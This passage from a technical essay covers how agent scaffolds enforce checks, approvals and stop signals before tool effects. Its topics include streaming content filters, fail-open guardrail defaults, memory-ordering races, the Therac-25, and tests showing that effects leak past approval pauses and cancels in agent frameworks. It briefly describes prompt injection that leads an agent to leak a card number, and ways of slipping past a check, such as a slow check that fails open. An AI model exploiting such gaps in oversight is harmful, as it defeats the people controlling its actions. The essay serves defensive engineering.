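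The model request can also trigger actions directly, because some tools run at the model provider during the request. The scaffold receives the results only after these tools have run, so a join in the scaffold can't hold the calls. Web search may be tolerable, but a hosted connection to the shop's ticket system could write a record before the verdict exists. The builder can wait for the check to finish before sending the request, or leave that tool out of the first request and offer it once the verdict is in.

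Some tool calls start before the model has finished its reply. Joshi tests the rule that only read-only calls may do this. Waiting for the whole reply adds seconds to each read, but after a call starts early, the reply can still break off or the provider can refuse to complete it, and the scaffold may then try again. Retrying a read repeats a little work, while retrying a refund may pay the customer a second time.

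Even reads need cleaning up after an abandoned reply. Joshi's corner cases include a model that receives "not run" for a read that did run, and a command that keeps running under an id the model never received. Joshi's own scaffold stops the early calls of a discarded reply and gives each one a result marked "discarded". The proposed test cuts the connection during an early read, then checks for leftover processes and results that belong to no call.

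A read-only call can leak data even though it changes nothing. Fetching a web page sends its address to whoever runs the site. If an attacker has planted instructions in a document, the agent may put a customer's card number into that address, and the number leaks before any database has changed. Anthropic's example hook automatically approves Claude's file-reading tools except for network paths, where reading a file means contacting another computer.

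So the builder has to consider where a read sends data as well as what it modifies. A lookup in the shop's own order table can run before the verdict if the scaffold doesn't release the result until then. A fetch from an address that the model composed should wait for the verdict, because the fetch itself is the commit point.

### Text that streams while a filter runs

Showing text to a customer is also an effect. The reply might contain another customer's address or a promise of a refund the shop doesn't owe, and the scaffold can't take back what the customer has already read. The commit point for each piece of text is the moment the system sends it to the screen.

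Streaming makes it harder to finish a check before releasing text, because users like to see words as the model produces them and a filter needs enough words to judge. *Content streaming*, Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, describes two modes. By default, the service collects text in a buffer, filters it and releases it in chunks, which amounts to a joined check on every chunk. With the Asynchronous Filter, the service releases text immediately and runs the filter at the same time. A violation stops the stream, but Microsoft guarantees the signal only within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 170 English words, so a typical 16-digit card number could appear in full before the stream stops.

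A sample in the documentation shows how far the filter can lag. A user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and by the time the filter reports protected material, the service has already sent all 991 characters that the report covers.

Microsoft recommends that applications using this mode redact text retroactively. Redaction is worth having, but the customer may already have read the text. Each filter report also includes a `check_offset`, which marks the position up to which moderation is complete and never decreases. In principle, a scaffold could receive text at full speed and show the customer only what lies before that position. Moderation would then finish before the customer sees the text, but much of the delay that the asynchronous mode had removed would return.

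When Microsoft (2023) announced the feature, customers had to apply for access, and Microsoft approved only those with suitable uses. Now any customer with permission to change the filter settings can turn it on. Microsoft suggests the feature for internal tools and creative writing, and the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same two modes for Amazon's model service, Bedrock, which also buffers by default. Bedrock's asynchronous mode doesn't support masking sensitive information. A tool can usually do more damage than a sentence, so it is odd that two cloud services hold back a few sentences by default until a filter has checked them, while OpenAI's SDK lets tools run without waiting.

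In a streamed run, Pydantic AI's parallel guard makes every tool that the framework runs wait, but the first pieces of the reply may reach the caller before the guard blocks. A separate component, `StreamGuardrail`, holds back each part of the reply until that part is complete and the guard has passed it. If a reply takes six seconds to generate and the guard takes 400 milliseconds, the customer sees the first word after 6.4 seconds. `run_stream()`, a common way of reading the stream, bypasses this component, so installing it isn't enough. During the wait, a support agent can show a sentence that the shop wrote in advance, such as "I'm looking into your order", which doesn't need checking.

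### When a check gives no verdict

Checks can also crash, lose their network connection or run past their deadline. A system fails open if it then lets the effect go ahead, and fails closed if it withholds the effect. The check-before-act rule forbids failing open, because precedence requires a recorded allow and a crashed check hasn't recorded one. Even so, several products fail open by default.

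OpenAI's Guardrails library, a separate product from the Agents SDK, wraps model calls in ready-made checks. If a check can't run, the library by default reports that the tripwire was not triggered and continues. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this "fail-safe mode", although in security engineering "fail-safe" usually means that the system stops when a check fails. The *Quickstart* gives an invalid model name as its example of a failure, so a developer who mistypes the name of the checking model gets a check that passes every message. Setting `raise_guardrail_errors=True` makes the library raise an exception instead.

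The Agents SDK, by contrast, passes the error to the caller when one of its guardrails crashes. But *fix(run): cancel sibling guardrail tasks when one raises* (adityasingh2400, 2026) showed that the other guardrails kept running afterward, and proposed cancelling them. A team that uses both products has opposite defaults for a guardrail crash. If an Agents SDK guardrail runs in parallel with the agent, the error may arrive after a tool has acted.

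In Claude Code, the outcome depends on how the hook fails. A `PreToolUse` callback that exceeds its time limit, which is ten minutes by default, blocks the call. If the callback crashes, the call continues to the normal permission rules, which may or may not stop it. Setting `onFailure: "block"` makes a crash block the call too, but has no effect if the callback catches its own error and returns an empty object, because Claude Code treats that as no decision. Catching errors is good practice in a logging hook, so a developer may well do the same in a hook meant to block unsafe calls. For the `PermissionRequest` event, the block counts only if it arrives before the application's own permission callback answers, so the failure handling itself contains a race. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier decides on permissions, is stricter and denies calls when the classifier produces no verdict.

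A check can fail open even when it correctly detects a problem. In Pydantic AI, a guard should return true, false or a result object. If it returns the label "unsafe" instead, Python treats the non-empty text as true, so the framework lets the message through and warns the developer. Pydantic plans to make this an error.

Failing closed delays refunds, and the shop can easily estimate how many. Suppose the fraud check fails on one request in 200 and the shop handles 10,000 refunds a month. Failing closed delays about 50 refunds a month that failing open would send unchecked. If failures are independent, a single retry reduces the failure rate to one in 40,000, or about one refund every four months. During an outage, however, every retry fails too. Failing closed then stops all automatic refunds until the service returns, so the shop needs a clerk who can take over.

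The time limit on a check also matters. If the system fails open at the limit, anyone who can slow the check past it can bypass the check, and a very long message may be enough to do so. If it fails closed, a short limit rejects some good refunds and a long one makes honest customers wait. A system may also have no limit, sometimes by accident. When Pydantic AI runs on Temporal, a system that repeats failed steps until they succeed, most unexpected errors in a guard cause unlimited retries by default. The system issues no bad refund while it retries, but without a cap on retries the case may never reach a clerk.

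## Passing a verdict or a stop signal between threads

A check can finish early, deny a refund and still not stop it, as in the unheard denial example. The verdict must also reach the thread that sends the payment. Many programs use a shared variable for this: the checker sets `stop = true`, and the worker reads `stop` before it sends anything. This can fail because compilers and processors rearrange reads and writes for speed, and by default they preserve only the behavior that a single thread running alone could observe.

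### A flag that arrives late or never

Suppose a worker written in C does arithmetic in a loop that begins `while (!stop)`. The compiler can determine that nothing inside the loop changes `stop`. Rereading it would be wasted work in a single-threaded program, so the compiler may read it once and keep the value in a register (a storage slot inside the processor). If it does, the loop keeps running even after the checker sets `stop` to `true`. Compilers do this mainly in optimised builds, so the worker may stop correctly on the developer's machine but keep running in production. A loop that calls a payment library usually avoids the problem because the compiler can't rule out that the library changes `stop`, but relying on this isn't safe. If the flag is declared atomic, the compiler can no longer assume that no other thread writes to it.

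Processors cause a different problem. Sewell, Sarkar and colleagues, in *x86-TSO* (2010), modelled the behaviour of Intel and AMD processors. In their model, each hardware thread has a store buffer, a queue in which its writes wait before they reach shared memory. The thread can read its own waiting writes, but other threads can't. The effect shows up in a litmus test, a tiny program whose possible results reveal what kind of memory a machine has. Here x and y both start at 0:

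| Thread A | Thread B |
|---|---|
| write x = 1 | write y = 1 |
| read y | read x |

Both threads can read 0, although no interleaving of the four steps produces this result. In any interleaving, whichever thread writes first, the other thread's read comes later and must return 1. But a real processor can hold each thread's write in that thread's buffer while both threads read the old zeros from memory.

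Now let x mean "this refund is denied" and y mean "the worker is sending this refund". The checker writes x, then reads y to check whether the denial is in time. The worker writes y, then reads x to check whether the refund has been denied. If both read 0, the scaffold reports that it stopped the refund, but the customer still gets the money.

A fence instruction between the write and the read prevents this by emptying the thread's store buffer. Both threads need a fence, because the bad result is still possible if only one has it. With both fences, at least one thread reads 1. If both read 1, the worker withholds the refund and the checker reports that the refund may have gone out, which is a nuisance but costs no money.

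This kind of result can be extremely rare. Sewell and colleagues ran a similar test, with an extra write in the middle of each thread, and saw the surprising outcome 4 times in 3.2 billion runs.

### A flag that arrives before its details

A verdict usually has more than one part. In this pseudocode, the checker fills in a record and then sets a flag to show that the record is ready:

```
# checker                      # worker
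record.amount = 80             if record.ready:
record.result = "deny"             if record.result == "allow":
record.ready  = true                   send_refund()
```

If the scaffold reuses the record, `result` may still hold "allow" from the previous refund. The worker can then read the new `ready` with the old `result` and send a refund that the check denied.

On Intel and AMD processors, the store buffer releases writes in the order the thread made them, so the hardware doesn't cause this fault. The compiler can still cause it by reordering the three assignments, because their order makes no difference to the checker's own thread. ARM processors, which are common in laptops and cloud servers, may reorder the checker's writes or the worker's reads even if the compiler doesn't. A scaffold can therefore work for years on Intel or AMD servers and fail after a move to ARM.

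The repair has two halves. The checker sets the flag with a release write, which can't take effect before the writes that precede it in the code. The worker reads the flag with an acquire read, which keeps the reads after it from happening early. If the acquire read returns the value that the release write stored, everything the checker did before the write happens before everything the worker does after the read. This is Lamport's message between processes again, with the flag as the message. In C++, the two halves look like this:

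```
ready.store(true, std::memory_order_release);     // checker
if (ready.load(std::memory_order_acquire)) ...    // worker
```

A release write alone doesn't help if the worker's processor fetches `result` before it reads `ready`. Pairing the release write with an acquire read still doesn't fix the litmus test above, because neither stops a thread's read from taking effect before its own earlier write to a different variable. Preventing that requires a fence or C++'s stronger default ordering for atomic variables.

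A lock also works, and is easier to get right. Freeing a lock acts as a release and taking it acts as an acquire, so the next thread to take it reads a complete record. Sewell and colleagues describe a Linux kernel lock that a thread takes by lowering a shared number from 1 to 0 with an atomic instruction, and frees by writing 1 with an ordinary write. The ordinary write is enough on these processors because everything the thread wrote while holding the lock leaves the store buffer before the 1 does. In 1999, kernel developers exchanged 119 messages about whether this was safe, and Intel's staff seem to have settled the question. Someone building a refund agent should use the lock provided by their programming language.

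Locks also let a builder stop thinking about store buffers. Memory is sequentially consistent if every run gives a result that some interleaving of the threads could have given, with each thread's steps in their written order. According to slides from the University of Kaiserslautern (2019), no multicore processor provides this. Under most memory models, however, a program behaves as though memory were sequentially consistent if none of its interleavings contains a data race. A data race occurs when two threads access the same location, at least one of them writes, and no synchronisation separates the two accesses. The builder therefore only needs to check interleavings for data races. Sewell and colleagues proved this guarantee for their model, including for programs that rely on the Linux lock. In C and C++, a program with a data race has no defined behaviour.

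### A verdict that changes after the worker reads it

A program can have a race without having a data race. In the run below, both threads take a lock whenever they access the verdict, so there is no data race and each thread reads the latest value.

| Time | Checker | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | | takes the lock, reads "allow", frees the lock |
| 20 ms | takes the lock, writes "deny", frees the lock | is building the request |
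| 60 ms | | sends the payment request (commit point) |

The worker acts on a verdict that was correct when the worker read it. This is the stale refund problem on a smaller scale, except that here the verdict itself changes between check and use.

One fix is to read the verdict and send the request under the same lock. A denial then arrives either before the worker reads the verdict, in which case the worker withholds the refund, or after the refund commits. The worker must hold the lock until the commit. If `send_refund` only queues a job for another thread, the worker releases the lock while the payment is still waiting, and a denial can again arrive between the read and the commit. Holding the lock during the network call also makes every check on this refund wait.

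If that takes too long, the worker can do the slow preparation first and then claim the refund in one short step. The scaffold keeps a generation number beside the verdict and raises it whenever the verdict changes. The worker reads both together, builds its request, and calls this function with the number it read:

```
claim(seen):
    with lock:
        if generation != seen or verdict != "allow":
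            return false
        generation = generation + 1
        verdict = "used"
        return true
```

The worker sends the request only if `claim` returns true. In the run above, the checker's denial would have raised the number from 7 to 8, so `claim(7)` would have failed. Processors offer the same operation as a single instruction, compare-and-swap, which writes a new value to a location only if the location still holds an expected value. Compare-and-swap can replace the lock if the number and the verdict fit together in one unit that the instruction can handle.

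Comparing only the verdict would be weaker, because the checker might deny the refund and then allow a different amount while the worker is building its request. The two "allow" values would match even though the worker never read the new verdict.

Once the claim succeeds, nothing in this design blocks the payment, so the claim is the commit point. If the checker tries to deny the refund after that, it reads "used" and can report that the denial came too late. A stop signal can work the same way by raising the generation number of every pending refund, but a tool that has already claimed its refund may still pay after the scaffold cancels it. If the machines share no memory, a conditional database write can replace `claim`.

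The generation number must never return to a value that a worker might still hold. A 64-bit number incremented a billion times a second takes more than 580 years to wrap around to zero, but a one-byte number does so after 256 increments.

### The Therac-25

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. A one-byte number that overflowed to zero contributed to a patient's death in 1987. The machine's software ran several tasks at once and coordinated them through shared variables. Testing a variable and setting it were separate steps, so another task could interrupt between them. The Therac-25 relied mostly on software for protection, whereas the older Therac-20 had independent protective circuits.

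Before a treatment, an operator could turn a turntable to a position where a light shone on the patient to help with alignment. The turntable then had to move to its treatment position before the beam came on. During set-up, a routine ran several hundred times and added one to a shared variable, `Class3`, on each pass. A concurrent task read `Class3` and checked the turntable's position only if the value wasn't zero. If the position was wrong, the task recorded a fault.

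The software added one to `Class3` on each pass, and because the variable was one byte long, it went from 255 to 0 on every 256th pass. In January 1987, an operator at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, pressed the "set" button just as `Class3` reached 0. The task skipped the position check and recorded no fault, and the software turned on the full beam with the turntable still in the alignment position. The patient was prescribed 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He died in April of complications related to the overdose. The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault at first and spent a week on the hardware before they found it in the code. They corrected it by setting `Class3` to a fixed nonzero value on each pass.

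A lock around `Class3` would not have saved the patient, because the program would still have read the wrong zero. The software also failed open. The routine that started the treatment required only that no fault had been recorded, so it handled a check that had never run the same way as one that had passed. If it had required a record that the position was correct for this treatment, the skipped check would have kept the beam off.

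Two earlier accidents, in Tyler, Texas, involved a flag that the software set too soon. Leveson and Turner describe an operator who typed "x" for X-ray, then quickly corrected it to "e" for electron. The keyboard task could mark data entry as complete before that correction. By then, the task that set the beam's parameters had read the old entry, and it did not reread it, while another task positioned the turntable according to the new one. Both patients died. Release and acquire wouldn't have helped, because they make visible what was written before the flag was set, and here the entry changed afterwards. A refund form that stays editable after someone clicks "approve" has the same flaw.

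The Therac-20 had the Tyler bug too, but its protective circuits kept the beam off, and the only symptom was blown fuses when students typed in unusual ways. After the Yakima accident, the manufacturer announced corrected software and hardware safeguards for the Therac-25, including a circuit that shut the beam off after a single excessive pulse.

### Checks on Python's event loop

Many scaffolds use asyncio, Python's standard event loop, which can switch tasks only at an `await`, according to Python's *Developing with asyncio*. This makes it look as though locks are unnecessary. But consider this code:

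```
if verdicts[call.id] == "allow":
    await write_log("refund starting")    # other tasks can run here
    await send_refund(call)
```

While the log entry is being written to disk, a fraud check on the same loop can change the verdict to "deny", but the refund still goes out. The race may be hard to reproduce because not every `await` leads to a switch. As the software company Mergify points out, a task keeps running when it awaits a function that never has to wait for anything. If `write_log` usually adds a line to a buffer and waits only when the buffer is full, the race can affect only the occasional refund.

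Moving the log line above the `if` helps but may not be enough, because `send_refund` may itself `await` before it sends the payment request, for example to open a connection. The worker should open the connection first, then call `claim`, then send the request. Since `claim` contains no `await`, no other task on the event loop can run between its test and its write.

A task that holds an ordinary thread lock across an `await` can freeze the whole program, because a second task on the same loop that tries to take the lock will block the thread, and the first task can never resume to release it. A task may hold an `asyncio.Lock` across an `await`, but Python's guide to asyncio and threads warns that this lock isn't designed for use between threads. Neither is `asyncio.Event`, an obvious choice for a stop signal. If a guard on a worker thread sets such an event directly, the loop may go on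 sleeping until something else wakes it. The guard should pass the call to the loop with `loop.call_soon_threadsafe(stop.set)`. These details affect any scaffold that runs its checks on the event loop and its tools on worker threads, as OpenAI's SDK does with ordinary synchronous tools.

The event loop can't handle even a thread-safe stop signal until the running task yields, so a task that computes for a second without an `await` can delay the stop by a second.

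Forgetting an `await` can disable a check. If `fraud_check` is an asynchronous function, `if fraud_check(call):` creates a coroutine object without running the check. Python treats that object as true, so every refund passes. Python also warns that the function "was never awaited", but the warning is easy to miss in a busy log. A denial can also go unnoticed if the check raises it as an error in a background task that no code awaits. The asyncio library logs that error only when Python discards the task object, and by then the refund may have gone out.

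### Python threads with and without the global lock

For most of Python's history, a global interpreter lock, or GIL, let only one thread of a process run Python code at a time, so reading or writing one dictionary entry behaved like a single step. Python programmers rarely ran into the faults with store buffers and half-written records, because a thread had to take the GIL before it could read what another had written.

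Even with the GIL, the interpreter could switch threads between `if verdict == "allow"` and the line that sent the refund, and a thread gave up the GIL whenever it waited for the network. Such switches were rare enough to hide mistakes. A post in the forum discussion *Atomic and thread safe in Python World* notes that many small demonstrations of thread races stopped working in Python 3.10 because the interpreter began checking for thread switches at fewer points, though the language doesn't guarantee this behavior. The blog post *The GIL Was Your Lock* reports a test program that had the same race in both runs but found no inconsistent states with the GIL and 346,925 without it.

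Since version 3.13, Python has also come in a free-threaded build, which can run without the GIL so that threads run Python code at the same time on different processor cores. Willison (2025) quotes the announcement that this build would be officially supported from version 3.14, with no decision yet on whether it would ever become the default. For version 3.15, Python (2026) lists a stable binary interface that makes it easier for packages with compiled parts to support the free-threaded build.

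A builder may not know which behaviour a scaffold has. According to Python's guide to free threading, importing a compiled package that isn't marked as compatible can turn the GIL back on for the whole process, with a warning. Upgrading that package to a compatible version could then leave the GIL off and remove a protection that nobody knew the refund code relied on. `sys._is_gil_enabled()` shows whether the GIL is on in the running process.

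Python's *Thread Safety Guarantees* lists what remains a single step without the GIL. Looking up a dictionary entry does, and so does appending to a list. Adding one to a stored number does not, so two checkers that both raise a generation number from 7 can both write 8, and one change disappears. Testing for a key and then deleting it isn't a single step either, and Python labels that pattern a TOCTOU fault. It recommends `pop`, which removes an entry and returns it in one operation. A dictionary of live allows can use this to enforce single use:

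```
grant = allows.pop(call.id, None)
if grant == call:
    await send_refund(call)
```

If two workers try this with the same id, only one receives the allow. A checker can also withdraw the allow with `pop`. If `pop` returns `None`, a worker has already taken the allow. The comparison with `call` prevents a worker from using an allow for $80 to pay $800.

While one thread sorts a list, the list looks empty to other threads. If a scaffold keeps a list of denied orders and checks `if 1042 in denied` during a sort, it won't find the order, and the refund will go through. A list of allowed orders is safer because the same timing would briefly block a valid refund instead.

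Python's guide recommends explicit locks over the internal locks of built-in types, which it describes as current implementation behaviour that isn't guaranteed to last. A gate that controls payments therefore needs a `threading.Lock` around `claim` in every build. If a worker only has to receive a finished verdict, a `queue.Queue` is simpler than a shared record. The checker puts the complete verdict on the queue and doesn't touch it again, and the worker waits for it to arrive. If the checker might still change its verdict afterwards, the worker also needs `claim`.

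## Making a pause or a stop hold across parallel branches

The `claim` function resolves a race between one checker and one worker over a single refund. But a pause or a stop has to cover everything a run has in progress, which may include several tool calls, helper agents and worker threads. In tests that Khan published in July 2026, none of six agent frameworks satisfied all four clauses for such controls.

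### What the documentation implies

None of the six frameworks formally guarantees that a pause stops everything else in the run, but the documentation suggests it does. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, writes that interrupts let developers "pause graph execution at specific points". OpenAI writes that "the run pauses until you approve or reject" a tool call. Both phrases describe a pause of the whole graph or run, and Khan found no warning in any framework's documentation that other effects go ahead during a pause. Khan therefore calls the failures a contract mismatch and leaves the maintainers to decide which are bugs.

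### Six frameworks tested without a model

Each of Khan's probes is the smallest workflow that can show one fault, and none uses a language model. Plain functions stand in for the agent's steps, and a function with an effect adds a line to a log where a real tool would pass its commit point. In OpenAI's SDK, where each step is a model reply, a script supplied the replies. Khan defined what counts as a violation in advance, so each probe has a yes-or-no result. The results were the same in at least three separate environments.

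| Framework | Another effect runs during an approval pause | Effect repeats on resume | Effect lands after a cancel | Effect lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (core 1.10.0) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | yes | no | yes | no |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | has no approval before actions | not tested | yes | lands first, then the late timeout error |
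| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Rejection failed wherever approval did, because a person can't prevent an effect that has already happened. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so Khan excludes it from the approval and rejection results. The other five frameworks all leaked. They represent four independent designs, since LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph.

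### How an effect gets past the pause

LangGraph runs an agent as a graph of functions, called nodes, in rounds called supersteps. All nodes that are ready at the start of a round run at the same time, and the next round starts when they finish. Suppose two nodes in the support agent's graph are ready in the same round, one that refunds the $80 after a manager approves and another that e-mails the customer.

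1. The refund node calls `interrupt()` to ask for approval. This raises an exception that ends the node, and LangGraph records a pause.
2. The e-mail node is already running in the same round. It tells the customer that $80 is on its way.
3. The round ends. LangGraph saves its state and returns the approval question to the application.
4. The manager reads the question and rejects the refund. No money leaves, but the customer already has the e-mail.

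A faster manager wouldn't help, because the question arrives only after the round has ended. Khan varied the length of the pause from zero to two seconds, and the effect occurred during the pause in all 20 runs at each length. In another test, the tool sent a real web request to a local server, which received it 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

To check that the result wasn't specific to hand-written examples, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows of three to eight nodes. Each had one approval node and one to three nodes with effects, and the remaining nodes were reads. All 577 effects in the same round as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 effects on parallel branches in later rounds did, because LangGraph starts no new round while it is paused. Nor did any of the 363 effects that came after the approval on its own branch.

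So an approval in LangGraph reliably holds back whatever comes after it, but not effects in parallel branches of the same round. An operator who has read only the words "pause graph execution" would expect the e-mail to wait too, although one could fairly read the code as requiring approval only for the refund. Until the documentation is clearer, a developer should put an approval in front of every effect that needs one and not rely on a pause in a parallel branch.

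### How often models trigger the fault

The fault can occur only when a model or a graph starts an effect alongside an approval. Khan gave five models ten invented tasks, each with one consequential tool and two read-only tools, and counted how often a model called the consequential tool in the same reply as a read-only one. When GPT-4o called the consequential tool, it did this 14% of the time, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

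Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran each model 100 times on each of three tasks, chosen because they tended to produce such replies. An effect went ahead during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. When Khan sent every effect through an external gate, none went ahead during the pause.

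Every reply that paired the calls led to a leak, partly because Khan's graph put the approval on one branch and the consequential effect on another. If the approval had come before the effect on the same branch, the effect would have waited, as all 363 such effects did in the random workflows, and only the harmless reads would have gone ahead. The 215 leaks therefore show how often these models pair calls on three selected tasks in a graph with this layout, not how often deployed agents leak.

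Khan also looked at τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service tasks written by others. GPT-4o and Claude mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. Of the 71 recorded batches of tool calls that included a consequential write, none also included a read. GPT-4o put two or more writes into one batch in 9 of 52 cases, and Claude never did.

The habit disappears when a task plainly asks for two changes. Khan gave GPT-4o five such operations, such as deploying software and notifying the team, and it issued both calls in one reply in all 500 runs. Khan chose these operations because they have two effects, but they aren't unusual. In τ-bench's reference solutions, 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two writes.

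Public bug reports are consistent with the τ-bench runs. Khan found 13 that describe failures of these controls: 5 about parallel approvals, 6 about repeated work on resume, and 2 about cancellation. None of the parallel-approval reports describes an effect that ran while someone was still deciding. Such effects may go unnoticed and so unreported, but the reports don't show that the fault is common.

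All these rates come from models that newer ones have since surpassed, and the next model may batch its calls more or less often. An agent that makes one change per reply today may not still do so after an upgrade. The mechanism doesn't depend on the model or its batching rate, because the probes contain no model.

### Serialise, leak or admit

Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has only three options. The argument makes two assumptions. Branches of one step can run at the same time and commit their effects independently, and an approval suspends only its own branch and stays open at least until the step hands control back to the caller. If such a step contains an approval and another effect, at least one of these must hold:

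- Serialisation: no other effect in the step commits until every approval in it has an answer.
- Leak: some effect commits during the pause.
- Admission: each effect waits for a verdict from a component that the step's own schedule doesn't control.

The proof has three cases, depending on what makes the e-mail wait for the manager. If nothing does, the e-mail leaks. If the framework's schedule does, the framework has serialised its effects. If another component does, that component is an admission point.

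The proof's step from "nothing makes it wait" to "it leaks" is a little too quick. The step is correct for LangGraph, because the round can't end until the e-mail node has finished. But if a framework asked the manager while a slow branch was still working, the e-mail might happen to go out after the decision. Even then, the decision and the e-mail would be concurrent in Lamport's sense, so the visibility condition would still fail.

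A builder can also design the system so that the assumptions don't hold. Branches can write their intended effects to a queue instead of committing them, and a separate program can carry them out later. But that program then has to check which effects are approved, which makes it an admission point.

Serialisation is often the easiest choice for a small scaffold. The scaffold can run a batch's reads together, collect a decision for every call that needs one, and then make the changes one at a time. This adds little delay when the model already works in that order. τ-bench's agent goes further and keeps only the first tool call in each reply. The delay grows when approvals are slow, since an e-mail may have to wait an hour for a manager to approve an unrelated call. Ordering one batch also doesn't control helper agents or threads left over from an earlier step.

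### A gate outside the framework

Khan's gate, SoundGate, is an admission point that runs as a separate process. A wrapper around each tool submits the intended effect, identified by its run and key, and performs it only if the gate answers "release". The gate applies its tests in a fixed order:

```
submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if run was cancelled:              refuse
    if (run, key) was released before: refuse as a duplicate
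    if (run, key) was rejected:        refuse
    if needs_approval:                 hold until someone decides
    otherwise:                         record the release, then release
```

In the e-mail example, the developer marks both calls as needing approval. The e-mail node still runs during the pause, but its submission stays at the gate and is discarded if rejected. Reads never go to the gate, so other branches can keep looking things up. Khan's implementation blocked every violation found in the six frameworks and still released approved effects. Khan also formally verified its core logic.

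The wrapper takes 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript and needs no change to a framework's own code. Finding every tool with an effect takes more work, because the gate covers only the effects that tools submit to it. Khan wrote a program that searches source code for unwrapped calls, but it can't follow calls that the code chooses at run time or look inside third-party packages. Models can also call tools that don't exist, as Llama 3.3 70B did in 117 of 1,000 runs. If a scaffold passes unknown names to a general-purpose handler, that handler needs the wrapper too.

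The operating system can enforce complete mediation more reliably than developers remembering to wrap every tool. Besides the restricted network described earlier, Khan tested Linux kernel hooks that block a tool's connections to any address except the gate's. Network rules don't cover every channel, so Khan also tested a system call filter. It stopped an unwrapped tool from writing a file, opening a local socket and creating shared memory, all of which the tool could do without the filter.

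A payment tool that can reach only the gate can't reach the payment company, even after a payment is released. Khan's confined tests needed no outside connection, but a real shop would need a forwarding service at the permitted address to send the released payments.

The gate adds little delay. Khan ran 20 τ-bench retail episodes with the gate approving every write immediately, and 20 without the gate. All 20 writes in the gated episodes went through, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds each, and a typical episode took about 37 seconds with or without the gate. A gate that must survive a crash has to save each release to disk before it responds, which took a median of about 7 to 11 milliseconds in most of Khan's load tests. When Khan killed such a gate mid-run and restarted it, it still refused the effects it had released or blocked before the crash.

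A gate outage is a bigger problem for the shop, because the wrappers then refuse every effect and no refunds go out. Refunds can also be lost when the scaffold crashes, because the gate records a release before the tool acts on it. If the crash comes between the release and the payment request, the gate refuses the retry as a duplicate and the customer gets nothing. The gate ensures that each refund happens at most once, but someone still has to look for refunds that never happened.

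### Effects that land after a cancel or a timeout

Cancelling a run often stops the code that is waiting for a tool without stopping the tool. Here is an example with invented times.

| Time | Caller | Worker thread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | starts the refund tool | prepares the request |
| 200 ms | cancels the run, which reports "cancelled" | is still preparing |
| 500 ms | tells the clerk that nothing was sent | sends the payment request (commit point) |

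Python's event loop can cancel an asynchronous task at an `await`, but it can't interrupt ordinary code on another thread. Khan found that worker threads still produced effects after cancellation in all five Python frameworks. OpenAI's SDK runs synchronous tools on such threads by default, so a developer can run into this problem without choosing to use threads. Purely asynchronous tools cancelled cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them, but not in LangGraph.js, where the cancel signal indicates that the run has aborted but JavaScript can't interrupt the underlying operation.

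The frameworks differ more in how they handle timeouts. The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a run, so Khan used general-purpose deadlines, and effects still occurred after the deadlines passed. CrewAI keeps the caller waiting past the deadline until the tool finishes, then reports a timeout even though the work succeeded. OpenAI's SDK does not allow its tool timeout on synchronous tools, which may annoy developers but is better than allowing a timeout that doesn't stop a payment.

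A gate blocks the late payment in the table because the run is already cancelled when the worker submits the payment at 500 milliseconds. If the tool has already sent its request and is waiting for the payment company's reply, no gate can stop the payment. The scaffold should then report the outcome as unknown, since "cancelled" would suggest that no money moved.

### What a Stop button has to do

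Joshi, whose November 2026 catalogue covers 30 decisions in the design of a harness, gives one of them to the Stop button. After the harness accepts a stop, the catalogue requires that:

- no tool starts and no new request goes to the model;
- the harness withdraws every open approval request from that turn;
- helper agents stop and say who stopped them;
- the model later hears only what is true about the stop;
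- the process exits with its stated code, after running its closing hooks.

This is narrower than Khan's clause on cancellation because it forbids new tools from starting but doesn't forbid a running tool from finishing. Joshi's proposed test is stricter and also checks for processes that are still alive.

Joshi's harness, Crewroom, passed its tests for the first three requirements and failed those for the last two. In one failed test, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect. After about 30 seconds the process exited with code 0, which normally means success. This happened in all three runs. In a single run of another test, a command with a three-second limit also finished after the harness had reported a timeout, and it held up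 the turn for 45 seconds. When Joshi killed the harness itself, the command died with it in all three runs. These are a few runs of one product in its non-interactive mode, but they show the same fault as Khan's probes, even though Joshi had written down the rule against it.

Falsely reporting an action as aborted can do more damage than the action taking effect after the stop. A model that reads "aborted" after a refund has gone through has good reason to issue it again, and the customer then gets $160. Joshi also warns against telling the model that someone denied a call when a stop closed the approval request. If an "Allow" button stays on screen after the stop, clicking it must do nothing.

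A harness can close the race between a stop and the next tool call by checking for a stop before every tool start and every model request. If it checked only once per step, a tool could still start after the stop. It can end a running command by killing the process group, which includes the command and the processes it started. Joshi's test presses Stop in each phase of a turn, including during a slow hook and while an approval is open, and repeats those two cases thirty times. It counts requests by sequence number because comparing timestamps can give the wrong result when two events occur in the same millisecond.

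### Effects that repeat on resume

When a person answers an approval request in LangGraph, the node runs again from its beginning rather than from the line where it paused, because the exception that caused the pause ended the function. This time, `interrupt()` returns the person's answer. If the node sends a payment and then asks a manager to confirm the case, it sends the payment again after the manager answers. LangChain documents this behaviour and gives the same warning for the JavaScript version.

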